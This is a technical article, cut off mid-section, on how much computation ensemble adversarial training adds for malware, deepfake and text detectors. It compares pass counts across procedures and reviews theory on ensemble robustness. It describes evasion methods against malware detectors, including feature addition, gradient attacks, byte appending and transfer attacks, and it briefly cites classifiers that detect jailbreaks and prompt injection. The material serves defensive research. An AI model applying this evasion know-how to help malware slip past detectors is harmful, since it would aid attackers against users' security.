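# The Cost of Ensemble Adversarial Training for Detectors, and the Cheaper Alternatives

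## Detectors, evasion attacks and the meanings of "ensemble"

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input is something a person may want to disguise, such as malware, a video with a synthetic face, or an essay written by a language model. People who make these have a reason to alter them until the detector lets them through. Adversarial training is a standard defence in which developers attack the detector during training and train it on the altered inputs, correctly labelled. Ensemble adversarial training uses altered inputs from several models or several attacks, in the hope that the detector will also withstand attacks it was not trained on. This takes a lot of computing time, because searching for alterations that evade detection is a long calculation and an ensemble repeats it.

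### A detector and its opponent

Most detectors compute a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that operators often set the threshold high to limit false alarms, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. A high threshold helps the attacker, who then needs a smaller drop in a malicious file's score to evade detection.

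Malware is a useful example because the attacker's rules are easy to state. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, describe each Windows program by a row of zeros and ones, where a 1 means the program has a feature, such as a call to a particular system function. They let the attacker turn a 0 into a 1, because an extra call that the program never uses does no harm, but not a 1 into a 0, because that could break the malware. With three features, a malicious file at [1,0,0] has four allowed versions (itself, [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]), while one at [0,1,1] has only two.

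The number of allowed versions doubles with every zero in the row. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, train Android malware detectors on 10,000 features, so an app with 50 of them would have 2^9950 allowed versions. Nobody can check them all, so both attacker and defender need a search directed at the harmful ones.

The add-only rule simplifies the attacker's real constraint, which is that the malware must keep working. Li and Li's attacker can add features by requesting extra permissions and inserting dead code, but can also hide existing features from the detector by renaming components, encrypting text strings and calling system functions indirectly.

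*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) uses "evasion attack" to mean changing malicious samples after training so that the detector classifies them as benign. The attacker does not influence the training data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) tested such attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, simulating attackers with increasing knowledge and skill, and found the detectors easy to evade.

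A claim that a detector is robust to such attacks is meaningful only if it states how much the attacker may alter the input. For images, the limit is usually a small number ε, the most by which any pixel may change (an ℓ∞ bound). For malware, it is more often a list of permitted operations, perhaps with a cap on how many may be used. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) limits its attack to appending at most 10,000 bytes to a file. With those bytes added, about 60% of 200 malicious samples evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes.

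The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the limit. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs. Li and Li also consider a grey-box attack, where the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm but not the defence or the learned parameters.

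An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target model can use a transfer attack. The attacker builds or borrows a source model that resembles the target, alters an input until the source model misclassifies it, and then submits that input to the target. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives transferability its own heading alongside white-box and black-box evasion.

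### What the percentages count

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. Malware papers usually call it the evasion rate and count only malicious files. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under a stated attack. The two add up to 100% if they share a denominator, but the denominators can differ. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files, and an attacker then gets 45 of those 90 past it. Robust accuracy on the 100 files is 45%. The success rate is 50% if it counts only the 90 files that needed altering, and 55% if it counts all 100, including the 10 that the detector missed before the attack.

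An evasion rate depends on the attack as well as the detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites a reinforcement learning attack that evaded a detector made of decision trees 68.64% of the time and MalConv 13.32% of the time. A different attack could evade MalConv more often than the decision-tree detector.

Results for deepfake and text detectors often include a third measure, AUC. This is the area under the curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC ignores the threshold in actual use, so it can make a detector under attack look better than it is. If every altered fake scores 0.4, every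 genuine item scores 0.1 and the operator's threshold is 0.5, the AUC is 1 but the detector misses every fake.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

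Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and S the set of allowed alterations. The loss L is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed alteration δ that most increases the loss for a given input and parameters. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data. If the loss stayed small for every allowed alteration, no permitted attack could succeed. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so training relies on an approximate search, called the inner attack, and the quality of that search limits how robust the model can be.

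For malware, Al-Dujaili and colleagues run the inner attack only on the malicious files. Each batch also includes benign files, which they leave unaltered because their developers would not want them flagged.

The cheapest inner attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It makes one forward computation to get the loss and one backward computation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. (One forward and one backward computation of one model on one batch make a *pass*, the natural unit for counting training cost.) It then keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every feature by ε in that direction:

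$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

With a gradient of (0.30, −0.02, 0.10) and ε = 0.1, the alteration is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). Such a crude step can work because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and average weight magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered digits reduced that rate to 17.9%.

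Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step and corrects itself as it goes:

1. Start at the input, or at a random point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the result has left the allowed set, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Return to step 2 until k steps are done.

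In one line, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues tested this search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they allow that there may be isolated alterations with higher loss that PGD misses.

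Neither method yields a valid malware file without modification, because both can produce fractional values, and a file either makes a system call or does not. Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the search use values between 0 and 1, round the result, and restore every 1 that the original file had. They keep the altered version only if its loss is higher than the original's. Two of their other methods move directly from one valid file to the next. Bit coordinate ascent switches on one feature per step, the one with the largest gradient, and bit gradient ascent switches on every feature whose share of the gradient is large enough.

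### Gradient masking

All of these attacks rely on the gradient. If it doesn't point in a useful direction, the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't, which researchers call gradient masking. FGSM training encourages gradient masking because it rewards any reduction in loss on one-step alterations, however the model achieves it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the model can either learn to resist these alterations or bend its loss surface so sharply around each training point that a single step no longer finds the harmful direction.

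Nor is the problem rare. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and found seven that leaned on masked gradients; they broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- black-box attacks beat white-box attacks;
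- attacks with no limit on the alteration still fail on some inputs;
- random guessing finds harmful alterations where the gradient finds none;
- a looser limit does not raise the success rate.

Goodfellow and colleagues' results already included a weak example of the second sign. Their trained network misclassified 17.9% of the digits altered to fool it, but 19.6% of those altered to fool its undefended counterpart. The third sign requires careful interpretation for malware, because an attacker who may only add features cannot change a file arbitrarily.

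Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD training does not cause gradient masking, but their judgment applies to training on one type of alteration. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST model on many-step attacks of three types. The model seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. A robustness figure measured only with the attack used in training, or only with FGSM, is therefore weak evidence.

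### Three procedures with one name

To counter masking, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the alterations on other models, whose gradients the model in training cannot influence, and called this Ensemble Adversarial Training. Researchers have since used the name for at least two other procedures, and a small example helps to distinguish them. It reuses the malicious file [1,0,0] and has two detectors, A and B. The scores below are invented, and a file that scores under 0.5 passes as benign.

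| Version of the file | A's score | B's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,0,0] (original) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| [1,1,0] | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| [1,0,1] | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| [1,1,1] | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

**Fixed-source training** is the 2017 procedure. A is the model in training, and B is a finished source model whose parameters stay frozen. The inner attack finds the version that lowers B's score the most, [1,0,1], and A trains on it with the label "malicious". The alteration transfers to A, which scores it at only 0.45, but this step does not use A's own worst case, [1,1,0]. Tramèr and colleagues also mix in clean inputs and alterations computed on the model in training, so [1,1,0] can still appear in another step.

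**Multi-attack training** uses several attacks to search for A's weak points and needs no second model. Suppose bit coordinate ascent, stopped after one step, returns [1,1,0], and bit gradient ascent returns [1,1,1]. With the usual logarithmic loss, A's loss is 2.30 on the first and 1.20 on the second. Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to train on these examples. Under "max", A trains only on the example with the higher loss, [1,1,0]. Under "avg", it trains on both, with a mean loss of 1.75. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a variant that draws a single attack at random for each step, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the attack types into one PGD search.

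**Joint ensemble training** combines A and B into one detector that averages their scores. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attack that average and update all members together. The search now selects [1,1,1], which has the lowest average score, although neither A nor B has its own lowest score there. Both members then train on it. Training A and B separately and averaging their scores afterwards is a different method, because no alteration used in training would target the combination.

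Papers use these names inconsistently. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reserve "ensemble adversarial training" for the fixed-source procedure. *CARE* (2024), a study of security classifiers, applies the name to both fixed-source training and the "max" and "avg" strategies, and credits the two strategies to a group other than Tramèr and Boneh. Li and Li distinguish fixed-source from joint training, but their names for them, "ensemble adversarial training" and "adversarial training of ensemble", are easy to confuse.

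The meaning of "ensemble" matters when comparing training times. Fixed-source training can use as few as one attack per training step, but it needs source models that are already trained. "Max" and "avg" run every attack at every training step, and joint training runs each attack step through every member of the ensemble. These procedures can also be combined. Li and Li train their own ensemble jointly, using the worst result of four separate attacks, each of 50 or 100 steps.

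## Counting the extra work: how each kind of ensemble multiplies training time

The cost of a training run is a product. Training goes through the data in batches, one trip through all the batches is an epoch, and the inner attack adds passes to every batch of every epoch. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) describes the run time in the same way, as gradient operations per example times examples times epochs. Some ensemble methods also do work once, before training starts. With c passes per batch, B batches per epoch, E epochs and F passes of one-off work:

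$$\text{total passes} = F + c \cdot B \cdot E$$

Ensembles mostly raise c, where added work increases training time the most. If a detector trains for 100 epochs of 1,000 batches, one extra pass per batch adds 100,000 passes, while a one-off pass adds only one. The examples below use this detector, with 10 steps in every attack (K = 10) and three models (M = 3) or three attacks wherever a procedure needs more than one. All models are the same size, and the inner attack alters every input in the batch. Ordinary training of one model takes 1 pass per batch, or 100,000 in all.

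### One model, one attack

Each of the K PGD steps takes one pass, and updating the detector's parameters on the altered batch takes one more, so c = K + 1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this count in *Adversarial Training for Free!* and put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of steps. The example needs 11 passes per batch, or 1.1 million in total. FGSM, where K = 1, would need 2 per batch.

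Other papers count differently. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the final pass and counts K-step training as K times slower, so the example's 11 becomes 10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts arithmetic instead of passes. In a training update, the backward computation takes about as much arithmetic as two forward ones, so the whole update is equivalent to three forward computations. An attack step is equivalent to about two, because it needs the gradient with respect to the input but not the weights. Ten steps and an update therefore take the equivalent of 23 forward computations, compared with 3 for ordinary training, or 7.7 times as much. That paper's own training loop takes 27, or 9 times as much as ordinary training, because it uses TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered versions of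 each input.

The finer count is closer to measured training time. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma found that 10-step training of two image classifiers took 6.2 and 6.7 times as long as ordinary training on the same hardware for the same number of epochs. So K + 1 overstates the slowdown relative to ordinary training. It is still adequate for comparing adversarial procedures, since attack steps make up most of the work in nearly all of them.

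### Several members

In joint ensemble training, the developer can attack the members together or separately. If the attack targets their average score, each step takes a pass through every member, so the attack costs MK passes and the updates cost M more. If the developer instead attacks each member alone and trains it on its own altered inputs, each member costs K + 1. Both arrangements give the same total:

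$$c_{\text{joint}} = M(K+1)$$

In the example, that is 33 passes per batch. *DVERGE* (2020) presents a way to train ensembles whose members have different weaknesses. It includes both arrangements, attacking the whole ensemble in its plain adversarial training and each member in its combined method.

The two totals differ if members also train on each other's altered inputs. Three members that each train on three altered versions of each batch need 9 updates per batch instead of 3, which raises the count to 39.

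Training three detectors adversarially but separately, then averaging their scores, takes 33 passes, the same as joint training. Joint training needs that many because there are three members to train and attack, and coordinating them adds no passes.

### Several attacks

Suppose multi-attack training runs A attacks on one model, with K₁ to K_A steps. To compare the results, "max" also needs a forward computation on each of the A finished alterations. If each counts as half a pass:

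$$c_{\text{max}} = \sum_{i=1}^{A} K_i + \frac{A}{2} + 1 \qquad\qquad c_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{A} K_i + A$$

"Avg" skips the comparison but updates on all A alterations. With three 10-step attacks, "max" takes 32.5 passes per batch and "avg" takes 33. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, likewise report that "max" takes nearly three times as long as training on one attack, and "avg" about as long as "max". Their timings support this, with 466 seconds per epoch for "max" and 479 for "avg", compared with 151 for a single attack.

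Drawing one attack at random for each batch brings the count back to K + 1 = 11 passes. Merging the attacks into one PGD search falls in between. Each step of the merged search computes one gradient, tries the update that each attack type would make, and continues from the one with the highest loss. With three attack types, each step needs three forward computations and one backward, about twice the work of a normal step, so ten steps and a weight update take 21 passes. Croce and Hein also estimate that this takes roughly twice the computation of normal adversarial training.

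Tramèr and Boneh list the linear growth in training time under "max" and "avg" as an open problem. Avoiding it would take an efficient search over all the allowed sets at once, which they expect to be hard when the sets barely overlap. Training a separate model for each threat doesn't avoid it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) considers attackers who differ only in how much they may alter the input, and finds that robustness learned at one limit carries over poorly to others. The usual remedy is to train one model per limit, so training time still grows linearly with the number of limits.

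### Frozen source models and one-off costs

In fixed-source training, M = 3 means the detector being trained plus two source models that are already trained. The training time depends on how the developer uses the source models.

Attacking all three models on every batch and training on all three results requires the most computation. It takes M(K + 1) = 33 passes, the same as joint training.

Tramèr and colleagues instead draw one of the models at random for each batch, so training takes K + 1 = 11 passes per batch however many source models there are. Their own runs took only about 1.5, because they used a one-step attack and altered only half of each batch. The original "Ensemble Adversarial Training" is therefore one of the methods of that name that need the least computation.

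A frozen model also allows a saving that a changing one does not. Its parameters stay the same, so its gradient at a given input does too, and the developer can compute its alterations once and store them. Only the batches that use the detector itself as the source then need a fresh attack, and on average that is one batch in M:

$$c_{\text{stored}} = \frac{K}{M} + 1 \qquad\qquad F_{\text{stored}} = (M-1)\,K\,B$$

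In the example, c falls to 4.33, and computing the stored alterations takes 2 × 10 × 1,000 = 20,000 passes, done once. The total is about 453,000 passes, less than half the number needed for adversarial training without source models. Tramèr and colleagues point out this saving but did not use it in their experiments.

This approach requires the developer to store two altered copies of the data, and the detector sees the same copies in every epoch. Image training often crops or flips each picture differently each time, so a stored alteration no longer fits exactly. A malware detector that takes a fixed row of features as input does not have this problem.

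One-off work saves time only if the training run is long enough. Spread over 100 epochs, the 20,000 passes add 0.2 passes per batch. In a five-epoch update of an existing detector, they would add 4, bringing the total to 8.3 per batch, much closer to the simple version's 11.

The source models also need training, unless the developer uses existing ones, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Training two sources in the ordinary way for 100 epochs adds 200,000 passes, nearly half as many as the stored-alteration run requires. Training them adversarially adds 2.2 million, more than the main run requires in either of its less compute-intensive versions. The same sources can be reused in later runs, however.

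### "33 times" and "3 times"

The table gives the totals for the example. The fixed-source rows leave out the cost of training the sources.

| Procedure | Passes per batch | Total passes | Relative to ordinary training of one model | Relative to 10-step adversarial training of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one model | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, three models | 3 | 300,000 | 3 | 0.27 |
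| Adversarial, one model | 11 | 1,100,000 | 11 | 1 |
| Joint ensemble training | 33 | 3,300,000 | 33 | 3 |
| Multi-attack, "max" | 32.5 | 3,250,000 | 32.5 | 2.95 |
| Multi-attack, "avg" | 33 | 3,300,000 | 33 | 3 |
| Multi-attack, merged search | 21 | 2,100,000 | 21 | 1.9 |
| Multi-attack, one attack at random | 11 | 1,100,000 | 11 | 1 |
| Fixed-source, every model attacked | 33 | 3,300,000 | 33 | 3 |
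| Fixed-source, one model at random | 11 | 1,100,000 | 11 | 1 |
| Fixed-source, stored alterations | 4.33, plus 20,000 once | 453,000 | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| Joint ensemble with "max" | 97.5 | 9,750,000 | 97.5 | 8.9 |

The joint run takes 33 times as long as training one undefended model, 11 times as long as training an undefended ensemble of three, and 3 times as long as adversarially training one model. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures, but the useful baseline is whatever the developer would otherwise do. Training time therefore rises threefold for a team that already trains its detector adversarially and 33-fold for a team with an undefended detector.

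When attacks differ in length, the multiplier also depends on which single attack is the baseline. In one experiment, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* used "avg" with attacks of 50, 100 and 50 steps, which takes 203 passes per batch. That is about four times as many as training on one of the 50-step attacks, but only about twice as many as training on the 100-step attack.

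The last row combines two kinds of ensemble by running each of three attacks through three members. The factors multiply, so training takes nearly 100 times as long as ordinary training. Li and Li's Android detector belongs in this row, but it uses more and longer attacks.

### What the count leaves out

The formulas assume that every procedure needs the same number of epochs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that K-step training takes "at least" K + 1 times as much computation, because it may need more epochs. Tramèr and colleagues trained the image classifier Inception v3 for 280 epochs with fixed sources, while an earlier group had needed 187 with plain one-step adversarial training. For a second network, Inception ResNet v2, the two methods took 175 and about 160 epochs. These increases, about 50% and 9%, differ too much to build into a formula.

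Memory limits caused part of that slower convergence. Tramèr and colleagues had to hold the source models in memory alongside the one in training, so they cut their batches from 32 images to 16. The Inception v3 run went from 150,000 updates to 450,000, but each update handled half as many images, so the number of images processed rose by only 50%. Pass counts are therefore comparable only at equal batch sizes. Joint training has a similar memory problem, since all its members must be available at every attack step.

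Adding processors shortens training time without reducing the computation required. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), 7-step training took roughly 7 times as long as ordinary training on two graphics processors but only about twice as long on eight, even though the amount of arithmetic per image was the same. A likely reason for the smaller multiple is that ordinary training made poor use of eight processors, and the attack gave them more to do. A multiple of elapsed time therefore means little unless the hardware is stated, and one measured on a large cluster can fail to reflect most of the extra computation.

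The time saved by parallel hardware depends on the procedure. With one processor per member, three members attacked separately can finish in about the time of one, so 33 passes take about as long as 11. The three attacks of multi-attack training can also run in parallel. Members attacked together must combine their gradients after every step, which takes time. The steps of a single PGD attack can't run in parallel, because each starts where the previous one ended.

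Adversarial training can still require more hardware than a team has. Shafahi and colleagues cite two projects that trained adversarially on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. One used 53 graphics processors and the other used 128, and each trained against a single type of alteration.

Tuning adds more training time because each attack has its own settings, and the number of combinations multiplies with each attack added. For a set of small colour images, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tried four step sizes for one attack, two for another and three for the last. That makes 24 combinations at 15 epochs each, or 360 epochs of tuning for each of the three training methods it compared. In the running example, the same search under "max" would take 11.7 million passes, 3.6 times as many as the final run. Gupta and colleagues say that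 developers may also need several runs to choose settings for Shafahi and colleagues' faster method, which reduces the time it saves.

**Retraining.** Malware changes, so detectors go out of date and need retraining. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) attack a detector, retrain it on the successful alterations, and repeat this for several rounds. Even without these rounds, a team that retrains its joint ensemble from scratch every three months needs 13.2 million passes a year instead of 3.3 million. Retraining adds less work when alterations are generated once and stored, because those of old files remain usable as long as the source models stay the same, and only new files need altering. However, an old source model may become a poor stand-in for the models that attackers use.

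Adversarial training does not make a single model slower to run, but a three-member ensemble needs three forward computations for every file it scans. For a product that scans millions of files, this extra computation could matter more than the computation used in training. Fixed-source and multi-attack training both produce a single model to run.

### When an attack step is not a gradient step

The formulas count passes because, for images, a pass accounts for nearly all the computation in an attack step. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an altered Windows program must also keep its format, its ability to run and its malicious behaviour. A gradient can indicate which features to change, but a working program with the changed features may not exist, and finding one requires a separate search.

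Many attacks therefore edit the file directly and observe the detector's response. One type, based on reinforcement learning, applies up to ten edits, such as adding an unused section or packing the file, and checks the detector's verdict as it goes. Another keeps a population of candidate edits, scores all of them against the detector, recombines the best and repeats. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) measured average times of 5.73 to 169 seconds per file, depending on the method. The reinforcement learning attack was the fastest, but its time excludes training the attacker.

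In Gupta and colleagues' timings for the smaller of their two networks, the 10-step attack added 5.7 hours to a run that processed 50,000 images 155 times, or just under 3 milliseconds per image. The fastest file attack took about 2,000 times as long. The hardware and models differ, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful, but it is enough to rule out some training schemes. Altering 10,000 malicious files in sequence at 5.73 seconds each takes 16 hours. Repeating this in each of 100 epochs would take 66 days, and at 169 seconds per file a single round would take almost 20 days. Developers who work with real files therefore have a strong reason to alter them once, or once per round of retraining, instead of in every batch. This avoids most of the repeated work, but the altered files become outdated as the detector changes.

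Adversarial training takes even longer for detectors that judge a program by its behaviour, because each altered version has to be run. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied a detector that reads reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that executes a suspicious file and records what it does. Each modification would require another 150-second run. Instead, they altered the detector's input directly, allowing only changes that a real program could produce, and this took 45 hours on average. They put the speedup at a factor of 1,360, which implies about 61,000 hours, or seven years, of sandbox time for the direct approach. If the list of permitted changes omits something attackers can do, the detector never trains on it.

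Rewritten text also takes a lot of computation to generate. Words are discrete, so a small step along the gradient does not lead to another word, and an attacker who wants a fluent paraphrase will usually generate one with a language model. The model produces one word or word fragment at a time, so a passage of 300 fragments takes 300 computations in sequence, whereas a detector can process the whole passage in one. The rewriting model may also be much larger than the detector, and some paraphrases will change the meaning, so the developer must discard them and try again. Using three rewriting models instead of one triples the computation spent on generating text, while the detector's own update still takes a single pass.

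## What theory says an ensemble can add

Training with three members or three attacks takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. No theorem gives the amount of robustness this adds. Existing results set limits on the gain or describe conditions under which there is one, and each applies only to certain ensembles and attackers.

### From known sources to a new attacker

Developers hope that the robustness from fixed-source training carries over to attacks computed on unfamiliar models. Tramèr and colleagues support this hope with a bound from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet one kind of data in training and another in use. With high probability (at least 1 − p), every model h that the developer could train satisfies

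$$\big|\hat R(h)-R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc} + 2\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

Here R̂ is the model's average loss on the N altered inputs used in training, and R* is its expected loss on the future attacker's inputs. The last two terms allow for the limited number of training examples and shrink as N grows. The term "disc" is the average distance between each source of training attacks and the future attacker. The distance for one source is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models agree on that source's alterations and how often they agree on the future attacker's.

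Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a detector misclassifies 5% of the training alterations, the sampling terms add 3 percentage points, and the distance is 0.10, its error against the future attacker is at most 18%. With a distance of 0.60, the limit is 68%, which guarantees little.

The proof requires bounded functions and assumes, for simplicity, that the model trains only on alterations from the frozen sources. It does not require the future attacker to respect the limit ε. The formal condition is that the attacks are not too different, which can exclude much weaker attacks as well as much stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues summarise the result more loosely as protection against attackers who are not "much stronger" on average.

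The main difficulty is that nobody can compute the distance, because the future attack is unknown and the definition takes the worst case over all pairs of models. If the models are flexible enough, some pair may agree on nearly all the training alterations and disagree on nearly all the future ones, which would push the distance towards 1 and make the bound useless. A white-box attack is also likely to be far from the training alterations, because it fools the finished detector much more than it fools other models. Tramèr and colleagues concede that stronger guarantees seem out of reach for large image collections, and rely on experiments there.

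Adding sources does not always improve the bound. If two sources each lie at a distance of 0.10 from the future attack, adding a third at 0.40 raises the average distance to 0.20. The detector might still become more robust, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### A floor on the ensemble's error

Li and Li analyse a detector that averages its members' scores. They compare each member with an ideal network on a set of altered inputs, using the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. Let η_i be the ideal score minus member i's score, and let e_i be the average of η_i² over the set. If the ensemble gives member i the weight w_i, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, its own gap is the weighted sum of the η_i. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

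$$e_{\text{ens}} = \sum_i w_i^2 e_i + \sum_{i\neq j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_i\eta_j]$$

Now assume that the members' errors are non-negatively correlated, in the sense that E[η_iη_j] ≥ 0 for every pair. This is plausible because the members learn the same task from the same data. The second sum is then zero or more, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side smaller. The first sum is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/e_i. With M members, of which the best has error e_min, this gives

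$$e_{\text{ens}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/e_i} \;\ge\; \frac{e_{\min}}{M}$$

The last step holds because no member's error is below e_min. (Li and Li write the correlation condition as a product of two averages, E[η_i]E[η_j]. The derivation needs the average of the product, which can have a different sign.)

If an ensemble's three members have errors of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.45, the best weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the ensemble's error cannot be below 0.12. The simpler bound, 0.30 divided by 3, gives 0.10.

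This is a floor on the error. It allows the ensemble to be up to three times better than its best member by this measure, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The actual error depends on the correlation that the derivation leaves out. If all M members have the same error e, the same weight and the same correlation ρ between their gaps (here E[η_iη_j]/e), the formula reduces to e(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M. For e = 0.30:

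| Correlation ρ | Three members | Ten members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.165 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the running example of 10-step attacks, joint training takes 33 passes per batch with three members and 110 with ten. At a correlation of 0.8, those 77 extra passes reduce the error only from 0.26 to 0.246, and adding more members could not bring it below 0.24.

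An ensemble can be worse than its best member. Suppose one member's score is always 0.5 too low and another's is always 1.0 too low, giving squared errors of 0.25 and 1.00. Their unweighted average is 0.75 too low, giving a squared error of 0.56. Li and Li likewise conclude that an ensemble's error can be arbitrarily large when its members cannot resist the attack, and their Android experiments support this.

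The theorem also concerns squared error rather than the evasion rate. Suppose a detector flags files with a positive raw score. If a malicious file's ideal score is 8 and its actual score is 3, the squared error is 25, but the detector still catches the file. If the ideal score is 0.1 and the actual score is −0.1, the squared error is 0.04, but the detector misses the file.

### Votes, and how often members fail together

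*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers models that do almost equally well on the same task. It proves that if their failures are independent, the chance that a majority vote is wrong falls exponentially as models are added. Under this assumption, an attack that fools each model 30% of the time fools the majority in an ensemble of three 21.6% of the time, and in an ensemble of eleven 7.8% of the time.

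Adding members to a vote makes it less accurate under attack if each member is wrong more than half the time. If the attack fools each member 60% of the time, the majority fails 64.8% of the time with three members and 75% with eleven. Most detectors therefore need adversarial training before adding members can help.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The paper has a version of the theorem for correlated members, but that version still requires diversity and starts from an attack aimed at one optimal model. An attacker who knows about the vote will instead look for alterations that fool several members at once.

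Text classifiers can fail together even when the attacker targets only one. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites an experiment with three neural networks of different designs. Texts altered to fool the first network succeeded every time, and they fooled the other two 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. If these rates refer to the same texts, a majority vote of the three would still fail on at least 90.2% of them, because the first network and one other form a majority.

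A member may add more if it uses different information from the others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) studies detectors of attempts to get harmful answers from a language model. Some are separate classifiers that read the exchange, and one is a probe that reads the language model's internal activity. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and adding the probe to a classifier improved robustness more than adding a second classifier. This result covers only one set of detectors, but it fits the role of ρ in the table.

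*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) gives a guarantee against false alarms for a detector that uses voting to catch prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. Each voter monitors one layer of the model and has a radius, the size of the smallest change to the model's internal activity that would flip the voter's decision on a harmless input. If a false alarm needs Γ votes, no change smaller than the Γ-th smallest radius can cause one. For example, if the radii are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 and a false alarm needs three votes, the guaranteed radius is 0.5.

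The vote thus protects against its weakest members, but its guaranteed radius of 0.5 is well below the best member's 1.2. The paper calls the 0.5 radius exact, but it is a lower bound, because a single change that flips three voters at once may have to be larger than the change needed to flip each one separately. The guarantee concerns false alarms and changes to internal activity. It does not limit how many words an attacker may rewrite.

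### Dissimilar gradients and smooth models

Measuring the correlation between members' failures does not give a way to train members that fail differently. *TRS* (2021) relates transfer between two models to two properties that training can influence. The first is the similarity of their loss gradients, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The second is smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so when β is small, the gradient at one point predicts the loss nearby well.

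One of the paper's theorems limits how often an alteration can make both models give the label that the attacker wants:

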